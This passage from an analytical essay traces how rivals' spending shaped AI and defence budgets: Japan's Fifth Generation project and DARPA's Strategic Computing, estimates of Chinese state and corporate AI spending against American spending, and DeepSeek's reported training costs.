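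Even so, American spending did not fall very far by historical standards. In 1998 it was about $280 billion in 2000 prices, slightly more than in 1980, when the Soviet Union was at the height of its military power. In 1993 the Pentagon had adopted a new standard for its forces, which was that they should be able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, for example against Iraq and North Korea. In Richardson's equation, this requirement would be part of g, the pressure to spend that remains when the rival has gone. Some of that pressure reflected real dangers, as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had shown, and some came from members of Congress who had bases and factories to protect.

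### Whether the United States also took more care

The clearest move toward greater caution came on 27 September 1991, a month after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev. Bush ordered American bombers to stand down from alert, so they no longer waited on runways with nuclear weapons aboard, ready to take off within minutes. He also took 450 Minuteman missiles off alert and withdrew most of the short-range nuclear weapons that American forces kept abroad and on ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The United States gave up little by taking these measures, and they greatly reduced the risk of an accident or a hasty launch. Bush could take them without waiting for a treaty because he no longer expected a surprise attack.

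In early 1992 Dick Cheney, Bush's defence secretary, said that the Pentagon would keep paying for research and prototypes but would be slower to put new weapons into production, since it no longer had to keep ahead of Soviet designs. The Osprey's skipped tests and the F-35's premature production both came years after the Soviet Union collapsed, even though this policy should have left more time for testing.

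The difference probably lies in who made the decision and what they stood to lose. A president could take bombers off alert with a single order, and no company lost a contract over it. More testing would have delayed programmes that generals, manufacturers and legislators all wanted to finish.

### What statistical studies find

One superpower rivalry can't show how states usually respond to a rival's spending, so researchers have looked for patterns across many countries. This is difficult because two rivals' budgets may rise together for reasons other than fear of each other, such as growth in both economies or worry about a third country. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, a review of statistical methods, warn that the strength of the response is also unlikely to stay the same over time. The American record supports this. An estimate based on 1968 to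 1985 might suggest that the United States hardly reacted to Soviet spending, or even reacted in the opposite direction, while one that included the 1990s would suggest a strong reaction.

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured the danger a country faced instead of its rival's budget. Using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, they first estimated each country's probability of becoming involved in a deadly military dispute with another state. They then tested whether that probability helped explain the country's military spending, after controlling for its economic output, its form of government, the spending of friendly countries, arms races, and any wars it was fighting. A rise of one percentage point in this probability was associated with a 3 per cent rise in military spending.

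If the relationship also works in reverse, a rival's retreat that lowered the yearly probability by five points would reduce spending by about 14 per cent. To explain the whole fall in American spending from 1989 to 1998, the probability would have had to drop by about 12 points. That is a large drop, but the end of the Cold War may have been a big enough event to cause it. By the same reasoning, the slowdown of 1976 should have had little effect, because a rival that buys the same number of tanks each year and has just invaded a neighbour does not look less likely to fight. These estimates are rough, because they apply an average across 165 countries to a superpower and assume that the relationship is equally strong in both directions.

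Böhmelt and Bove (2014), in *Forecasting military expenditure*, tested how well the same model predicted budgets that had not been used to fit it. A country's previous spending and its economic and political characteristics improved the forecasts most. The security environment helped less than they expected, and a simpler version without the weaker predictors was slightly more accurate. Threats can still be important, because most last for years and last year's budget already reflects them, and a variable that rarely changes can't improve a forecast much. But the results show how strongly budgets tend to continue as they were, and why the effect of a modest fall in a rival's effort may be hard to detect among the other influences on a budget.

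The response may also depend on who governs. von Hagen Jamar (2017) found that in the long nineteenth century, democracies, whose leaders had to answer to a broad electorate, invested in their armed forces in proportion to the foreign threats they faced, while autocracies responded less to changes in threat. The Soviet Union fits this pattern in the early 1970s, when it kept building as the United States cut. If the pattern still holds, Washington would react more to Chinese restraint than Beijing would to American restraint. The United States in 1983 does not fit the prediction about Washington well, although its voters had by then stopped asking for more military spending.

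## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

In 1983, when the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had slowed, many Americans were more worried about Japan. Japanese companies were selling cars and televisions worldwide, and within a decade they had overtaken American firms in memory chips. The Japanese government also wanted to build computers that could reason. Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that this plan set off a global AI race that lasted more than ten years.

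### What Japan planned and what it spent

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and work began the following year. Engineers divided earlier computers into four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. MITI wanted the fifth generation to differ in how it worked as well as in its parts.

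In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps that a programmer would have to list in an ordinary program. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule is that a parent's mother is a grandmother. If asked for Yumi's grandmother, the computer searches for a person who fits the rule and finds Aiko. Each use of a rule is an inference. A question about medicine or engineering may need a huge number of inferences, and the logic machines of the early 1980s could make only about 10,000 a second. The Japanese wanted at least 100 million a second, and planned to get there by splitting each search among many processors working in parallel.

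Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the project's planned budget at $500 million over ten years. He points out that the project was basic research, with no plans for commercial products. The budget was also small for the computer industry. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that in the late 1980s an IBM executive said his company had to spend $1 billion a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers.

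By the time the project ended in 1992, it had cost a little over ¥50 billion. In yen, that seems to be about half of what Americans expected, since the planned $500 million would have been about ¥110 billion at the 1981 exchange rate. The gap looks smaller in dollars because the yen had risen a lot by 1992. At that year's rate, the project cost about $400 million, or four-fifths of the plan.

### How Americans used the Japanese threat

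The loudest warnings came from Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. MITI had consulted him on the project, and he gave a speech at the Tokyo conference praising it and calling for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and leave the United States as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large American project in response.

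American AI researchers had a reason to welcome the threat from Japan. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had cut their funding sharply in the early 1970s, after they promised thinking machines and failed to deliver them. In Garvey's account, Feigenbaum saw that the government would pay to stop Japan from fulfilling the promise of AI, even though it might no longer fund AI on that promise alone.

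DARPA already had a plan. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought a decade of tight budgets had left good ideas unused. In the autumn of 1981 he proposed a major new programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper. Roland and Shiman began their history under a DARPA contract and interviewed many of the people involved. They call it a coincidence that Kahn made his proposal just as Japan was announcing its project.

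The plan's budget was only loosely tied to any particular rival, since the foreign threat used to justify it changed between drafts while the proposed spending stayed roughly the same. In September 1982 Kahn justified a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million by pointing to Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By May 1983 he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the foreign threat and was requesting $689 million for the first phase. The October version, which DARPA took to Congress, proposed about $600 million for the first phase and had "New-Generation Computing Technology" in its title, echoing the name of the Japanese project.

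Concern about Japan persuaded Congress to fund DARPA's programme. At a hearing in April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended spending substantially more. Feigenbaum testified to another House committee and compared DARPA to MITI. Congress approved the programme, which DARPA called the Strategic Computing Initiative, and President Reagan signed the bill in December 1983.

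Cooper later admitted that he and his colleagues had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". He and Kahn had visited Japan and returned convinced that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. But Cooper told this story in the 1990s, and Garvey warns that once the Japanese project had a reputation as a failure, many Americans claimed to have seen through it from the beginning. Still, evidence from 1983 supports his account. Battista would hardly have accused DARPA of indifference if Cooper, its director, had been visibly frightened, and a frightened Kahn would probably have kept Japan in his May draft.

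Other people were sincerely alarmed, including Cooper's own boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, and Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dertouzos expected Japanese companies to take American ideas to market first, as they had done before. He wrote to the heads of computer companies, and partly in response, Control Data's chairman, William Norris, invited 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company that opened in September 1983 with 19 members. Each member paid a joining fee and chose which research to fund. The companies that funded a piece of research shared exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years.

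American companies had been wary of joint research because competitors who work together risk breaking antitrust law. Besides affecting the budget, fear of Japan led Congress to reduce that risk in 1984.

Britain reacted too. Japan had invited it to join the project, and in October 1981 the British government sent a delegation of officials, academics and business people to Tokyo. It then set up the Alvey Programme, which funded research on chips and software as well as AI. The European Community had a larger programme, ESPRIT. The table gives the sums reported by Garvey and by Roland and Shiman.

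| Programme | Who paid | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | $500 million planned | 1982–92 |
| Strategic Computing | American government | about $1 billion | 1983–93 |
| MCC | American companies | about $300 million | first eight years |
| Alvey | British government and companies | about $500 million | 1984–90 |
| ESPRIT | European Community and companies | $1.5 billion | first five years |

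Together, the four Western programmes cost more than six times what Japan had planned to spend. The comparison is crude because the programmes covered much more than AI, and the Europeans and Americans would have paid for some of the research anyway. Garvey also thinks that the size of Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT, which would mean that Western governments were partly competing with each other. That is doubtful because an engineering magazine was already describing ESPRIT in November 1983, a month before Congress funded Strategic Computing.

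This was not an arms race in the sense used here. Japan's project was civilian, and Strategic Computing at its peak took up less than 0.05 per cent of American defence spending. There is no sign that Japan raised its budget when the others reacted. Americans were responding more to Japanese companies' earlier success in cars and chips than to MITI's spending on AI.

### When the threat shrank

Some people doubted the threat from the start. In October 1983 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book and pointed out that American researchers had made nearly identical claims for their own machines in 1958. The failure of those earlier claims was a reason to doubt the Japanese ones.

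It is harder to tell when the people who had been alarmed became less so. David Brandin, the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, wrote about the Fifth Generation in August 1982. Garvey calls the tone of that piece hysteric, but a book Brandin co-wrote in 1987 was much more sober. The wider public saw the results in October 1989, when the Japanese showed their machine at Argonne National Laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), the machine impressed the experts but did less for AI than they had anticipated. By the time the project ended in 1992, American journalists were using it as an example of how even MITI could back the wrong technology.

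That verdict may have been too harsh. Tokyo College's *The Next Generation Computer* argues that American visitors looked for the aims of American AI research, did not find them, and failed to notice that the Japanese had different ones. But their misunderstanding should still have calmed Washington, because American behaviour depended on what Americans believed.

American spending did not follow these changes in opinion. Strategic Computing received $68 million in fiscal 1985, $102 million in 1987 and $132 million in 1988. The 1988 budget was its highest, and it came after informed people had begun to calm down.

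### Why DARPA cut its AI research

The first cuts to Strategic Computing were a response to the federal deficit. In late 1985 Congress reduced funding for military research, and the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act then forced further cuts. Reagan exempted military pay and his missile defence programme, so agencies such as DARPA had to absorb more of the loss. The administration had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986. After the cuts, and after Congress had reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University, $104 million remained.

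This round of cuts affected AI research only slightly. Its share of the programme's budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986 and rose to $22.9 million the next year, while the budget for parallel computers dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. DARPA's leaders also preferred other projects. In 1987 they spent $40 million on tank and anti-tank weapons, to improve the American position against Soviet armour, and $100 million on an aircraft that might fly into orbit.

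The deep cuts to AI began after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million that year to less than $31 million in 1989. Universities had few other sources of funding because, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains, most federal support for AI had come from DARPA and other defence agencies.

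Schwartz's objection was technical. He thought that AI's methods worked on small problems but broke down on large ones. For example, a planning program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to check for a five-step plan and 10 billion for a ten-step plan. Faster computers help, but they can't keep up with that growth, so researchers needed better ideas, and Schwartz did not believe that a crash programme could buy them. He compared such an attempt to trying to row to the moon. He cut funding for expert systems the most, from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990, and cancelled the programme's self-driving vehicle. But he gave more money to speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and started new work on machine learning and neural networks.

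This doesn't look like a general loss of interest in AI, and Japan's failure seems even less likely to have been among the reasons for it. Schwartz complained that DARPA had sold Strategic Computing to Congress amid hysteria over the Fifth Generation, but he didn't argue that the United States could now relax. He took IBM's spending to keep up with the Japanese as proof that DARPA's budget was too small to change the industry by itself and should go where progress was already fast.

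Congress was also losing patience and wanted products after five years of promises. In 1988 DARPA told the Air Force to turn its "Pilot's Associate", an AI assistant for fighter pilots, from an experiment into something ready to install in existing aircraft. The order came shortly after one of the two competing teams gave a very successful demonstration. An Air Force scientist on the project thought the change ruined it.

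The strongest hint that Japan's weakness mattered comes from the arguments people made to save AI research. Robert Simpson, who managed part of DARPA's AI research, listed more than 80 AI systems that were in use or at the prototype stage, and said that the price of one bomber would pay for a decade of research. He didn't mention Japan in the arguments that Roland and Shiman record, though he surely would have five years earlier. Perhaps he left it out because it would no longer have persuaded anyone.

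### Whether the weaker rival eased the pressure

At most, Japan's disappointing results removed an argument that might have protected American AI research. They did not cause the cuts. The deficit law was unrelated to the Fifth Generation, and Schwartz began cutting about two years before the machine's American debut.

Officials in Washington were also growing more worried about Japan in these years. By 1989 the Cold War was ending, and economic competition with Japan was replacing it as the main concern of many of them. If that worry had determined the AI budget, the budget should have grown. Instead the government put its money into faster computers for science and engineering. A new initiative in high-performance computing took over the most successful part of Strategic Computing and soon had far more money than the old programme ever did.

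DARPA also lost faith in AI and cut its funding in the early 1970s, after similar promises and disappointments. No foreign AI programme had just failed then, so disappointment alone was evidently enough to cause the cuts.

The two programmes seem mainly to have run into the same technical problem. Both produced impressive parallel computers, but not the reasoning systems that were supposed to run on them. Both budgets rose in the early 1980s and shrank or ended around 1990. That pattern alone doesn't show that the Americans eased off because the Japanese had, since it could have occurred even if neither side was watching the other by the end.

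The cuts didn't make American AI development more cautious, either. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of researchers who feared that unreliable software would control nuclear weapons, had objected to Strategic Computing from the beginning. They predicted that the self-driving vehicle, officially meant for reconnaissance, would become a robot tank. Their opposition apparently improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Schwartz eventually cancelled the vehicle because he doubted its technology. By then, DARPA had hired seven teams of defence contractors to work on aircraft and bombs that could find their own targets.

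A rival's failure could reduce spending without making anyone feel safer. If Japan had built a machine that reasoned well, it would have frightened Congress again and shown Schwartz that the methods could work on large problems. Japan's failure was evidence that they couldn't yet. Such evidence gives a government a reason to spend less, even if it considers the rival as dangerous as before.

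## China's smaller AI spending as seen from Washington

The planned budget of Japan's Fifth Generation project was public, but the Chinese government's accounts do not show AI separately, so Americans who worried about Chinese spending had to estimate it. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020.

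Jamieson didn't specify that she meant government money or research, but many people took her figures that way. For example, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) cites an article that compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. Acharya and Arnold, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to estimate what the Chinese state had really spent.

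### The 2019 estimate

They started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which itemised $63.3 billion of state spending on research and development. For each kind of research, they chose a programme that published descriptions of its projects. They estimated what share of that programme's money went to AI and assumed the share was the same for all state research of that kind.

The estimate for basic research used data on grants from China's main science foundation. A keyword search of a grant database suggested that AI projects received 3.1 per cent of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories, the share was 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included.

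AI's share of applied research was harder to estimate, because the government's calls for proposals described each project only briefly. Of 594 projects, 22 explicitly involved AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. Including anything "smart", autonomous or robotic raised the number to 85, though much of that money probably paid for hardware. Acharya and Arnold estimated that 3 to 10 per cent of the funds went to AI.

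The military figure is little more than a guess. The ministry did not state the purpose of another $44.8 billion of science spending. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold treated all of it as military, assumed that 60 per cent went to research, and applied a similar range of estimates for AI's share of that research.

| Kind of research | Chinese state spending, 2018 | Share for AI | AI spending |
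|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold offered these numbers only as a rough order of magnitude, but they were much surer that the Chinese state was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. Spending $70 billion would have exceeded the ministry's itemised research spending across all fields. The likely total was in the same range as what the American government planned to spend in fiscal 2020, about $4 billion for defence and nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies.

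Part of the confusion came from guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. The 48 funds that seemed relevant to AI had announced targets of $628 billion. But Chinese guidance funds overall had raised no more than a third of what they announced, and they invested it over several years in AI and other technologies. On generous assumptions, Acharya and Arnold estimated that the funds had put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and only a fraction of that would have paid for research. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) also found it unclear how much of the money in Chinese announcements was actually being spent.

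The lower estimate doesn't seem to have calmed the American debate much. The Next Web column *Why China’s ‘military AI budget’ is irrelevant* (2019) dismissed it within days, on the grounds that all AI is military AI. If so, a small military budget doesn't show that China is spending little, because spending by every Chinese technology company counts too. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, still warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended raising American spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, almost four times the top of Acharya and Arnold's range for China. The commission also worried about China's talent and ambition, so lower Chinese spending would have addressed only some of its concerns.

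### What the two countries spend now

By 2026, company spending on data centres and chips far exceeded the state research budgets. A team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI this year and the United States $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. China would therefore spend about a quarter as much as the United States. The capital expenditure of China's big technology companies is about one-eighth that of their American counterparts.

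The two ratios differ mainly because the larger Chinese total includes more kinds of spenders and spending. In the United States, a few giant companies do most of the building. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* explains that in China, state-backed telecoms operators and a wider range of firms also do a lot of it, and a count of the big internet companies misses them. The think tank's total also includes $60 billion for training and running models, which is not capital expenditure.

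The table shows how much each addition matters. It uses $840 billion as the American figure throughout, and the first Chinese amount is one-eighth of that.

| What counts as Chinese AI spending | Amount | Share of $840 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of big technology companies | about $105 billion | about 13% |
| Capital expenditure of all firms | $160 billion | 19% |
| All capital expenditure, plus training and running models | $220 billion | 26% |

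The last row probably overstates China's relative spending. If the $840 billion covers only capital expenditure, the fair comparison is the 19 per cent in the row above. Some of the $60 billion may also pay for using data centres already counted in the $160 billion.

Other estimates are close to that middle row. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, or 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, is not listed, so Rhodium's total presumably leaves out one of the biggest spenders. The credit rating agency Moody's puts Chinese firms' spending at $140 billion to $165 billion and that of six American firms at more than $785 billion, Caixin Global (2026) reported in September. Moody's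 expects the American firms to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

The gap in private investment is far wider. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index, gives 2025 totals of $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China. The ratio is 23 to 1, almost double that of 2024. But these totals leave out much of the state money that serves as venture capital in China, so they are a poorer measure of the two countries' effort than the data-centre figures.

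China spends less than the United States by all these measures, but none of them shows its spending falling. Rhodium's $139 billion is about twice the figure for 2025, and Rhodium forecasts more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2027. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025. The ratio is now closer to six to one. A planner in Washington might feel fairly safe given the current level of Chinese spending, but one who reacted to the trend would want to speed up.

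China's AI spending may still fall. The Chinese companies' AI labs bring in less than 8 per cent of what the companies are spending on infrastructure this year. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, meaning the cash left after investment, went from 170 billion yuan last year to minus 16 billion in the first half of this year, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects a shortage of money to constrain China more than a shortage of chips in the long run. If he is right, Washington may soon face an actual fall in a rival's spending, which is the situation the argument about a rival's spending is meant to address.

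### Military budgets

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, about three times the AI research budget of fiscal 2020. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because most of the 2026 request would buy uncrewed aircraft, including their engines and wings as well as their software.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can produce a comparable number for China. The top of Acharya and Arnold's range for 2018 was nine times the bottom, and they did not know whether the unexplained spending was military. CSET researchers later examined more than 18,300 public contracts from the Chinese armed forces. They concluded that China might be spending as much as the United States on military AI, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. Public contracts can't settle the question either, because the most sensitive projects are the least likely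 to appear in them, and they don't cover software that military research institutes write themselves.

The evidence that China spends less on AI covers company spending, which outsiders can see. Its military spending on AI, which bears most directly on a war, is still hard to see, so an official who fears the Chinese military has no particular reason to relax because Alibaba has a smaller budget than Amazon. But secrecy can't fully explain why Washington still feels pressure to move quickly. Most people who talk about the AI race mean the race to build the most capable models, and big data centres matter more for that than military contracts.

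### Why no lead seems large enough

On a recent trip to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard from several people that stricter export controls would widen the American lead over China and so make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. This matters because Amodei treats the size of the lead as the limit on how much American companies can slow down.

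Judging by American policy, Qian thinks Washington's view of its lead over China is "the larger, the better". Tests of what the best models can do have put China months behind throughout the past year, yet people keep describing it as about to catch up. She attributes this to people adding other things to the comparison. Someone who concedes that Chinese models are worse can still point out that China has more engineers, electricity or data, which might let it catch up later. Another version of the argument is that if America leads in building the best models and China is better at putting AI to use, slowing down at the frontier would give away America's only advantage.

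Qian argues that the supposed Chinese advantages in talent, electricity and data are weaker than they look, or wouldn't matter during a slowdown:

- **Talent:** some prominent researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments.
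- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is of little use without advanced chips to run on it.
- **Data:** only about 1.1 per cent of the web is in Chinese, and companies such as WeChat keep outsiders away from what their users write. Labs in both countries therefore start from much the same, mostly Western, internet. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised training material, and the Chinese industry that produces it is at an early stage.

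The point about chips is convincing for a slowdown of a year or so, but less convincing over ten years. By then Chinese factories might make good enough chips in large numbers, and cheap electricity would become a real advantage. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but this seems irrelevant, because a data centre needs a lot of power in one place however many people share the grid. People who expect a long competition can therefore reasonably take electricity supply into account. They would still need to explain why a short delay for safety tests would set the United States back much in a competition that lasts that long.

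Her claim that the real obstacle is anxiety is harder to check. It rests partly on conversations during one trip, and people who can't name a sufficient lead in advance might still recognise one. But it fits what happened to the 2019 estimate, when people responded to a low figure for one kind of spending by counting another kind. It would also explain why Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more care, has so far predicted Washington's behaviour poorly. Their model assumes that everybody measures the lead in the same way. If American officials measure it by whatever China does best, a fall in Chinese data-centre spending won't make the lead look any bigger to them.

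Even figures showing that China spends far less than the United States can add to the alarm. In late 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that China's top technology firms would spend more than $70 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about a seventh of the American figure at the time. Semafor reported the forecast as a sign that the companies were moving at full speed, because more of the money would now go to Chinese chipmakers and make the country more self-sufficient.

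In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres over five years. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that Chinese officials had announced the same sum in January 2025. The plan comes to about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $760 billion that American firms were due to spend in 2026. Comparing the five-year total with that single year's spending would wrongly put the Chinese plan at two-fifths of the American effort.

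### Whether spending understates China's strength

Washington's worry would be reasonable if China got much more for its money. Xiong Wei, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated in December 2025 that the capital expenditure of China's leading internet companies was about a tenth of their American counterparts', but that their models performed about as well, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check*. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was only 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on Arena, which ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. This doesn't contradict Qian, because two models can write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions even if one is months behind at harder work.

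Lower costs in China explain only part of the gap in data-centre spending. Moody's notes that land and construction are cheaper there, but Goldman Sachs found that Chinese companies have usually spent 50 to 75 per cent of their capital expenditure on foreign chips, which those savings don't affect. If chips cost the same in both countries and everything else cost half as much in China, Rhodium's $139 billion would buy what $174 billion to $209 billion buys in the United States. That would raise China's spending from about 17 per cent of an American total of $800 billion to between 22 and 26 per cent.

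State support is another reason to distrust the company figures. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, subsidised computing power, and AI laboratories set up by local governments. The state has also become a part-owner of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. RAND expected this support to help China stay at least a close second to the United States, although the state wastes some of it, for example by giving scarce chips to companies that use them badly. The fund equals only about 1 per cent of what American companies are spending in a single year. State support matters mainly because it could keep Chinese labs going after private investors had given up, so a fall in Chinese companies' budgets might mean less than it appeared to.

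The best argument that budgets are the wrong measure is how widely people use Chinese AI. Most Chinese labs let anyone download and run their models. Luong told the congressional commission on China in *Two Loops* (2026) that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (Expansión, 2026) reports estimates cited by Rhodium that Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, compared with $2 to $4 for Anthropic's Claude. Because of these low prices and free downloads, all Chinese models together earn only about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Revenue therefore understates their use even more than spending does.

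Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) argues that American policy pays too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models, where the United States is strong. China is competing to put AI into factories, robots and other devices, and it controls many of the magnets, batteries and raw materials they need. Its government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, although Rhodium considers these targets vague.

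But if this is the real danger, it is a weak argument for building more powerful American models as fast as possible, because training a better model next year won't produce any magnets. Rhodium mainly recommends that the United States and its allies build supply chains outside China and agree on standards that keep Chinese equipment out of sensitive networks. They could do both while their AI companies took a few extra months for safety tests. People who cite adoption to argue against a slowdown have identified a real Chinese strength, but they haven't shown that developing frontier models faster would counter it.

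### What companies tell investors

Perhaps the gap hasn't eased the pressure because the companies aren't spending to beat China. Executives' statements to shareholders are a useful check on this, since executives can face lawsuits for misleading them. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for any data centres it didn't need for AI. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that Microsoft had been short of computing capacity for many quarters and expected to remain so until at least the end of its financial year. The same week, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it.

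None of these explanations depends on what China spends, though China does sometimes come up. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in January 2025 that he expected one open model to become the worldwide standard, and that it was important for America's advantage that the standard be American. These are only a few remarks by four executives, not a systematic count, and executives naturally talk to investors about profit and to senators about China. The companies probably have sufficient commercial reason to spend, and some also care about foreign competition.

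The American companies' contracts are a better guide to their spending than their public statements. According to Moody's, the six biggest American firms have committed to about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not started. They will owe that money even if Alibaba stops building.

An August commentary in Caixin Global takes the opposite view, attributing the American companies' borrowing and building partly to fierce competition from low-cost Chinese alternatives and a narrowing technological gap. This is partly right, since some American businesses do move routine work to cheap Chinese models. But that pressure comes from China's low prices, not from large Chinese budgets. A Chinese company that spent less and still gave away a good model would worry its American competitors just as much.

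Another Caixin Global commentary, from July, attributes the American boom to "animal spirits", with investors willing to fund huge losses in the hope of future breakthroughs. The revenue figures make that plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, while American data-centre investment is about $800 billion. The data centres serve other customers too, but the companies are clearly building for expected rather than existing demand. On this view, a loss of confidence on Wall Street would slow American AI much sooner than a cut in Chinese spending would.

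An American president who slowed the construction of data centres would risk a visibly weaker economy, whatever China did. The China Finance 40 Forum team expects investment by the big American cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US economic growth this year, while AI investment in China should add less than 0.4 points to Chinese growth.

That reason applies much less to careful testing than to construction, which can continue while a company tests a finished model for another two months. Fear of China matters more for testing, since Qian found people citing China's supposed advantages as an argument against regulation. A Chinese retreat might weaken that argument. It might also encourage American companies to build more, because with fewer cheap rivals they could charge higher prices and expect a better return on each data centre.

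## DeepSeek and the chip controls as tests of a rival with fewer resources

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that it had cost $5.6 million to train. The next month it released R1, which built on V3 and could reason through problems step by step. R1's release made V3's low cost famous. Most Americans who spoke up were alarmed rather than relieved that a rival had spent so little.

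### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek set out the calculation in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The main stage used 2,048 chips for about 54 days. DeepSeek stated that the resulting cost excluded its earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries and what the company actually paid for its chips.

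Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, which he valued at around $1 billion. If the reports were right, the V3 training run used about 4 per cent of them. He guessed that the major American labs had at most two or three times as many. Amodei runs a competitor and couldn't confirm the number, but DeepSeek's own list of the costs it excluded supports his main point that running the company cost far more than training V3.

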